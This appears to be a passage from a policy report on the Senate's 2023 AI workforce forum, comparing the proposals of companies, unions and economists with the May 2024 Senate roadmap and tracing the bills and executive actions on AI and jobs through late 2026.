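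### What the employers offered

Schumer closed the forum by listing what he had learned. His first point was that government had to create guardrails to prevent job displacement and protect workers' rights. None of the four companies had asked in writing for guardrails against displacement.

Among the employers, Indeed came closest to accepting binding rules. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hyams (2023) wanted any law to require human oversight of AI tools with serious consequences, testing for unfair bias, and some transparency for the people the tools affect. He cited a well-known 2003 study in which applicants with Black-sounding names had to send 50 percent more applications to get the same number of callbacks, and warned that an AI system trained on such decisions will copy them. UNITE HERE had the same worry about hiring software but wanted a government agency to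 approve each tool. Hyams spoke instead of standards for companies' internal policies and testing, a single standard across jurisdictions, and protection for companies' proprietary information.

The other companies committed themselves to less. Accenture reported that 96 percent of executives in its survey supported "some level" of regulation, but that phrase is vague, and the company didn't endorse a specific protection for workers. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Knox (2023) wrote that Microsoft believed workers should have a say, but all of her recommendations to Congress concerned training and education. Mastercard described its internal rules for AI but made no requests of Congress. It also reported using AI to analyze the "overall sentiment" of its employees. Castillo wanted to restrict employers' collection of data on workers' emotional states, so she and Mastercard might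 well have disagreed about this practice.

The companies were more specific about training. Accenture spent $1 billion a year on it, or roughly $1,400 for each of its 733,000 people. It filled 20 percent of its entry-level jobs in North America through apprenticeships, and opened nearly half of its entry-level jobs in the United States to people without a four-year degree. However, a 2024 study by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School found that when companies dropped a degree requirement, the share of new hires without degrees in those jobs rose by only about 3.5 percentage points.

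Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn offered a free online certificate in generative AI. Over 220,000 Americans had used the material since June, and a little over 7,000 of them, about 3 percent, had finished the course and passed the exam. Free access alone did not get most users a credential, though some may have found what they needed without finishing and others may have only just begun.

### Which workers each training plan would help

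Griffiths, in *Written Statement*, came closest to the unions in what she asked of employers. She wanted companies to plan ahead for displaced staff, and thought nobody should lose a job if their employer could have retrained them. She did not propose a law to require this. Most of her other ideas were about increasing the supply of skilled people, through measures such as AI education from kindergarten, easier immigration for foreign graduates, and a federal academy that would train 200 to 400 digital specialists a year.

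| Proposed by | Main training proposal | Who would benefit first |
|---|---|---|
| UNITE HERE | Federal money for centers run by unions and employers | Current hospitality workers, including those who lose their jobs |
| Keyser | Registered apprenticeships | People entering skilled trades |
| Knox | Federal Pell grants for short courses; more money for individual training | Students and workers who choose a course |
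| Griffiths | AI education at every level; retraining by employers | Students and current employees |
| Atkinson | More statistics and computing in high school; better services for laid-off workers | Teenagers and the unemployed |

The hospitality union's plan was practical but narrow. Its members speak many languages, and some struggle to switch from an Apple device to an Android one. The union's centers could teach them on the equipment they would use at work. But the union wanted to retrain people for other jobs in the same industry, which would help less if AI reduced employment across hotels and restaurants.

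Atkinson noted that 87 percent of high school students pass a geometry class, but only 7.7 percent pass statistics and 6 percent take computer science. He wanted federal incentives to change this. Statistics is probably useful in many careers, but the case for computing has become less certain because employment of young software developers has fallen since 2023. New high school courses would also not help a claims processor who loses a job at 50. Atkinson wanted a better online service for such workers, with free skills tests and career advice, and more spending on programs that help people change jobs. In 2015 the United States ranked 33rd of 34 countries on that spending as a share of the economy.

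### Whether retraining works

The senators asked the companies about using AI to retrain people whose jobs it might affect, according to the HR Policy Association. Schumer spoke of a program like Trade Adjustment Assistance, which had stopped accepting newly displaced workers in July 2022, when its legal authority lapsed.

Its record is mixed. In 2012 the research company Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that the participants were still earning less four years later, partly because people in training are not working. The comparison may also have missed ways the participants were already worse off. The economist Benjamin Hyman later made a better comparison by using the fact that some government investigators approved more applications than others, so whether a group of workers got help depended partly on luck. Over ten years, workers who got help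 earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

General job training has done less well. In a large randomized trial of the main federal programs, which Mathematica reported in 2017, people who could get money for training did not earn significantly more over 30 months than people who got only counseling and job-search help. This result is a reason for caution about Microsoft's plan to put more money into individual training through much the same system.

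Programs that train people for specific jobs that employers need to fill have better results. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of such programs in 2022 and found that earnings rose by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. Apprenticeships and the union training centers resemble these programs more than a free online course does. But the programs screened their applicants, who were mostly low-wage workers, so the results may not apply to an experienced office worker whose occupation is disappearing. Such programs also depend on someone knowing which jobs will last, and that is harder to predict with AI than with imports.

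### Union demands in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, UNITE HERE repeated to the Senate three of the four requests it had made in 2023. Aramayo (2025), in *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, told the labor committee that more than two-thirds of the union's members now had contracts requiring negotiation over technology. Some agreements let housekeeping software recommend the order in which rooms are cleaned but not dictate it, a distinction the union had drawn in 2023. The union won these terms without the PRO Act, but hotel workers without a union gained nothing from them.

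Aramayo still wanted Congress to prevent discrimination by workplace software and leave final decisions to people, but he dropped the request for a government agency to certify hiring tools. He also raised public safety concerns. A self-checkout kiosk at a baseball stadium may sell beer to underage or drunk customers, and hotel guests who check in by machine bypass front-desk staff trained to notice human trafficking. These arguments could appeal to senators who have little interest in union rights, though better kiosks might resolve some of the concerns.

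In December 2023, Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, announced meetings where workers and union leaders would advise the company's developers. They also agreed to jointly support policies on skills. The arrangement was a voluntary version of what UNITE HERE had asked Congress to encourage.

The nurses remained more confrontational. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reported that some nurses on strike in New York in early 2026 carried signs telling patients to ask for a real nurse. The chip company Nvidia and a partner had launched a virtual nurse that cost $9 an hour to run, while registered nurses earned roughly $40. National Nurses United did not rule out that AI could help its members, but it was campaigning for a federal law that would set a minimum number of nurses per patient. Such a law would protect nurses'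 jobs by keeping hospitals from staffing below the minimum, whether or not an AI system proved safe.

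## From the forum to the May 2024 roadmap, and what Congress did next

Schumer closed the forum by concluding that government had to create guardrails against job displacement, put federal money into science and technical education, and support immigration by skilled workers. In his prepared remarks, he argued that the guardrails would also help the industry, because a public backlash against mass displacement would "undermine the ability to innovate." He thought everyone could agree that AI posed a "very real and pressing risk" to the workforce. But Strain had submitted a statement calling fears of technological unemployment overblown, so Schumer's staff may well have drafted these conclusions before the discussion.

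Schumer mentioned $32 billion for AI innovation, a figure from the second forum, but said it included education and training programs that Congress had already authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, so not all of the proposed spending was new. Authorizing a program only permits spending on it, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. On immigration, Schumer also said that foreign workers must have the same workplace rights as Americans.

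He told reporters afterwards that he had "some degree of optimism," according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Must Have Voice in AI, Schumer Says* (2023). Rounds suggested that AI could reduce burnout and leave nurses more time for patients. The nurses' union had just asked Congress to keep AI out of hospitals until developers and hospitals proved it safe.

### What the roadmap recommended

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its 31-page roadmap in May 2024. A little over one page covers the workforce.

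The first recommendation there encourages "efforts to ensure" that employers, unions, civil society and others are consulted as companies develop and deploy AI, but it does not specify who should make these efforts. The senators were slightly more specific about federal employees. They wanted committees to look for ways to consider these employees' views on the AI that agencies buy or use, and to review how much agencies have to tell employees about new technology.

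The senators encouraged legislation to train private-sector workers for an economy with AI. The legislation might reward businesses for planning how to combine new technology with retrained employees, and workers for retraining at community colleges and universities. The senators did not mention apprenticeships or training centers run by unions. In a separate chapter on innovation, they asked for money for the unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, including the National Science Foundation's workforce programs.

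In the May 2024 roadmap, Schumer's guardrails against displacement became a recommendation to study the problem. The senators encouraged "exploration" of how increasingly capable general-purpose AI would affect work in the long term. They also encouraged a policy framework that included ways to combat "disruptive workforce displacement," and listed companies' own best practices among the possible solutions.

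They also asked committees to consider legislation to improve the immigration system for highly skilled scientists and engineers, but left out Schumer's point about equal rights at work. They recommended that the federal government retrain its staff and recruit AI specialists through programs such as the U.S. Digital Service and the Presidential Management Fellows.

The workforce section endorses only one bill, S. 2138, the Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act. It would have authorized the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to measure how many jobs automation destroyed and created and which skills employers wanted. It would also have set up a board to advise the Labor Department on training.

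### The forum's proposals compared with the roadmap

In this table, "adopted" means only that the senators endorsed an idea, since the roadmap has no legal force.

| Proposal | Who made it | In the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Involve workers in decisions about AI | UNITE HERE; Microsoft agreed in principle | Softened: encourages consultation but creates no duty |
| Pass the PRO Act | UNITE HERE | Absent |
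| Require employers to bargain over AI | Salaam, Castillo | Absent |
| Limit surveillance of workers | Salaam, Castillo, Acemoglu | Absent as a workplace rule; supports a general data privacy law |
| Require human oversight of hiring and firing software | Hyams, UNITE HERE | Softened: asks whether some "high impact tasks" need best practices on human involvement |
| Prove AI safe before hospitals use it | Castillo | Softened: asks committees to consider safeguards for patients |
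| Support training | Knox, Griffiths, Atkinson, UNITE HERE and others | Adopted in general terms, without an amount |
| Ease immigration for skilled workers | Griffiths | Adopted as a request to consider legislation |
| Tax labor and capital equally | Acemoglu | Absent |
| Improve unemployment insurance | Atkinson | Absent |
| Expand work-sharing and guarantee jobs | Gaspard | Absent |
| Set up a commission to plan for AGI | Korinek | Softened: encourages study of displacement and AGI, without a commission or deadline |
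| Start a small basic income | Korinek | Absent |

No proposal that would have cost employers money or restricted how they managed people made it into the roadmap intact. This is not surprising, since two Democrats and two Republicans had to agree on the document, and they wrote that their list was not exhaustive. The official summary of the forum is also selective. It attributes the call for training to "many participants" and the call for consulting workers to "some," and it omits bargaining, although all five unions had asked in writing for stronger bargaining rights.

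Whether a bill had Republican support seems to have mattered more than how demanding it was. LegiScan's *US SB2440* (2023) lists five Democratic sponsors and no Republicans for a bill that would only have created a government task force on employers' surveillance of workers. Like S. 2138, it had been before the Senate labor committee since the summer of 2023, but the roadmap does not mention it. The roadmap also omits unemployment insurance, which is harder to explain because the request came from Atkinson, who wanted companies to automate faster.

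The recommendation on displacement resembles Korinek's proposal. In the national security chapter, the senators also asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how much risk it posed, and build a policy framework on the results. Korinek had asked for similar planning. But no public evidence shows that either passage came from him. Schumer was talking about displacement months before he heard Korinek, the eighth forum discussed the risks of highly capable AI at length, and the summary of the workforce forum doesn't mention AGI.

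S. 2138 cannot have come from the forum, because Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it on June 22, 2023, with Todd Young, one of the roadmap's four authors. They had introduced bills with the same name and purpose in June 2019, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Want Government to Help Workers Prepare for Automation* (2019), and in 2021. The forum may have given Young a chance to promote the bill.

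### Reactions

The American Federation of Teachers welcomed the roadmap on the day it came out. Its president, Randi Weingarten, who had attended the first forum, called the roadmap "heartening" in a press release and said it laid the foundation for a bill that would give workers a say and "push for good union jobs." Her reading was generous, since the senators had named unions as one of several groups to consult and recommended nothing to increase the number of union jobs.

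Civil-society groups were harsher. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that a long list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law. Her institute and several others published a "shadow report" arguing that the senators had put the industry's interests ahead of the public's.

The workforce section gave employers no new duties. They were more worried about state and city rules. In September 2024, Ken Meyer testified to the Senate's employment subcommittee for the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a professional association. He complained that New York City's new rules on automated hiring tools might lead small businesses to avoid AI, and asked for a uniform federal standard, as Hyams had at the forum. *Reading the Room* (2025), the hearing record from the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, lists no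 union official among the four witnesses, although the AFL-CIO's technology institute and National Nurses United submitted written statements.

Congress did not enact the federal standard Meyer wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to keep states from regulating AI. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, but an order cannot replace those laws with a federal employment standard.

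Nearly two years after the roadmap, forty organizations complained in a letter to Congress that the Senate had "yet to consider comprehensive legislation" (Economic Policy Institute, *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*). The signers included Weingarten's union, along with the Communications Workers and the Food and Commercial Workers, which had both sent speakers to the workforce forum.

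### Attempts to measure AI's effect on jobs

Congress does not appear to have enacted any bill specifically about AI and employment between the roadmap and early December 2026. According to LegiScan's *Workforce DATA Act* (2023), the Senate referred S. 2138 to the labor committee on the day Peters introduced it and took no further action. Two House members introduced an identical bill on November 30, 2023, with the same result. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

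After the bill died, the idea returned in the AI DATA Act, which Young proposed with Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The act would strengthen federal statistics on AI and work. Two former heads of the BLS endorsed it in Kelly's announcement, *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*.

Banks and Hickenlooper also have their own bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Banks introduced in December 2025. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, let the Labor Department hire AI experts, and require it to track how workers move between affected jobs. Banks promoted the bill at a subcommittee hearing on July 29, 2026, where the witnesses mostly expected AI to change jobs rather than cause mass unemployment. One of them, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, suggested adding each worker's occupation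 to the wage records that employers already file, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). This could show which jobs were shrinking without anyone having to decide whether AI was the cause.

The AWARE Act, a House bill by Michigan Republican Tim Walberg, has advanced further. It would require the BLS to collect data on AI's effects on hiring, wages and hours. The House labor committee approved it 19 to 14 on June 25, 2026. The committee split largely by party, although data collection was the least controversial idea in the roadmap's workforce section. Only one Democrat voted for the bill, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*.

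Complaints about the lack of data predate the forum. When promoting his bill, Congressman Tim Walberg pointed out that Congress had told the BLS in 2019 to plan how to track automation's effects. The resulting report found that policymakers didn't have the data they needed.

### Bills on reporting layoffs

In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs related to AI to the Labor Department. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to require reports regarding artificial intelligence-related job impacts*, the department would publish a quarterly summary and write rules on which privately held companies must report.

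The PREPARE Act has a narrower requirement. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but sharing data on how they use AI would be voluntary. Senator Mark Warner proposed a third version in April 2026. According to the summary of his *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), participating organizations would submit combined figures that don't identify individuals.

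States acted first, and by December 2026 three of them required companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers had blamed on AI so far that year, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025.

Such figures depend on what employers choose to say. A company might blame AI because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or avoid mentioning it because customers would be angry. A legal duty to report would do more to discourage companies from hiding AI's role than from exaggerating it. It would also miss companies that stop hiring beginners, which is where the evidence of harm is strongest.

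### Training, immigration and federal hiring

Congress did enact one of the forum's training proposals, in a law that had little to do with AI. Knox had asked for federal Pell grants, which help low-income students pay for college, to cover short courses. The tax and budget law of July 2025 extended the grants to job-training programs as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026. Lawmakers from both parties had been proposing this for years, so little of the credit belongs to the forum. Acemoglu had wanted Congress to reduce the tax advantage of machines, but the same law increased it by enlarging the deduction for equipment.

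Other training bills did not get as far. At the September 2024 hearing, Hickenlooper promoted his Lifelong Learning Act, and his Republican counterpart, Mike Braun of Indiana, promoted a bill to teach federal managers about AI. Hickenlooper said some employers hesitated to pay for training that might soon be out of date. Warner's Investing in American Workers Act of December 2025 would offer a tax credit to employers that train their staff, the kind of incentive the roadmap recommended. The credit would reduce what employers pay for training but would not keep the training from going out of date.

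The government moved in the opposite direction from the roadmap on skilled immigration. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. He had already ended the Presidential Management Fellows program and turned the U.S. Digital Service into the Department of Government Efficiency, whose main purpose was to cut costs. In December 2025 the administration announced the Tech Force, a program to recruit about 1,000 technologists into government.

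### The Trump administration's workforce measures

Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Under that order, the Labor Department had advised employers to give workers real input into AI systems and, where there was a union, to bargain in good faith over those systems. The advice was voluntary, but it was more specific than the roadmap about consulting workers.

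The new administration concentrated on skills. In April 2025 Trump ordered a review of all federal workforce programs and, in a separate order, set up a task force on AI education. The second order also directed the Labor Department to work with employers on apprenticeships in AI-related occupations, according to the CHRO Association's *New Executive Order Focused on Building AI Talent*. Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for "rapid retraining" of workers displaced by AI. HR Dive reported that the Labor Department was to pay for this from its existing discretionary funds, without new money from Congress.

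The plan also included an AI Workforce Hub to study AI's effects on the labor market, much as S. 2138 would have done. In November 2025 the department planned to launch it in January. In April 2026 an official said it would open in "the coming months," according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* lists the hub's 41 founding partners, which have promised to share data and insights. They include all four companies from the 2023 forum but no unions. This may be partly because payroll companies and job sites have data that unions lack. But unions know things that hiring data doesn't show, such as whether software has made a hotel housekeeper's day harder.

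### A commission and a larger safety net

On March 11, 2026, Senator Mike Rounds, who had co-hosted the forum where Korinek spoke, and Senator Mark Warner introduced the Economy of the Future Commission Act, the bill closest to Korinek's proposal. It would create a commission of members of Congress and outside experts to forecast AI's effects on employment within seven months of enactment and recommend legislation within 13. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026) lists retraining, unemployment insurance and taxation among the commission's subjects. The last two were not in the roadmap.

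The announcement does not mention the forum or Korinek, though Rounds may have remembered the forum. The commission would be less radical than what Korinek wanted. He asked for plans for specific scenarios, including the rapid arrival of AGI, and the announcement contains nothing comparable.

Microsoft and ITIF, which both had speakers at the forum, endorsed the commission, as did Google, Meta and SHRM. No union appears on Warner's list of supporters. Two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a companion bill in April. While Congress considered creating a commission, the American Enterprise Institute, where Strain works, and the Urban Institute set up a private one. Its chairs are Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House, according to the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*.

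By autumn 2026 Democrats were no longer waiting for a commission. In September Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would have the companies benefiting most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers. The bill is closer to the taxes on AI that Lyons raised at the forum than to anything in the roadmap. Kelly's document on the bill, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), includes praise from the presidents of the Teamsters and the teachers' union.

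On October 23, Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill to expand unemployment insurance, with Schumer, by then the minority leader, as a co-sponsor. It would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers and pay benefits for up to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). States now typically pay benefits for up to 26 weeks.

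Schumer thus came to support an idea that Atkinson had given him in 2023 and that he and his colleagues had left out of the roadmap. But by then his party was in the minority, and all of the bill's sponsors were Democrats. The 52 weeks would also help mainly in a deep recession. If AI eliminated most jobs in a few occupations while the rest of the economy did well, unemployment might never reach 8.5 percent, and a laid-off claims processor would not get the extra weeks.
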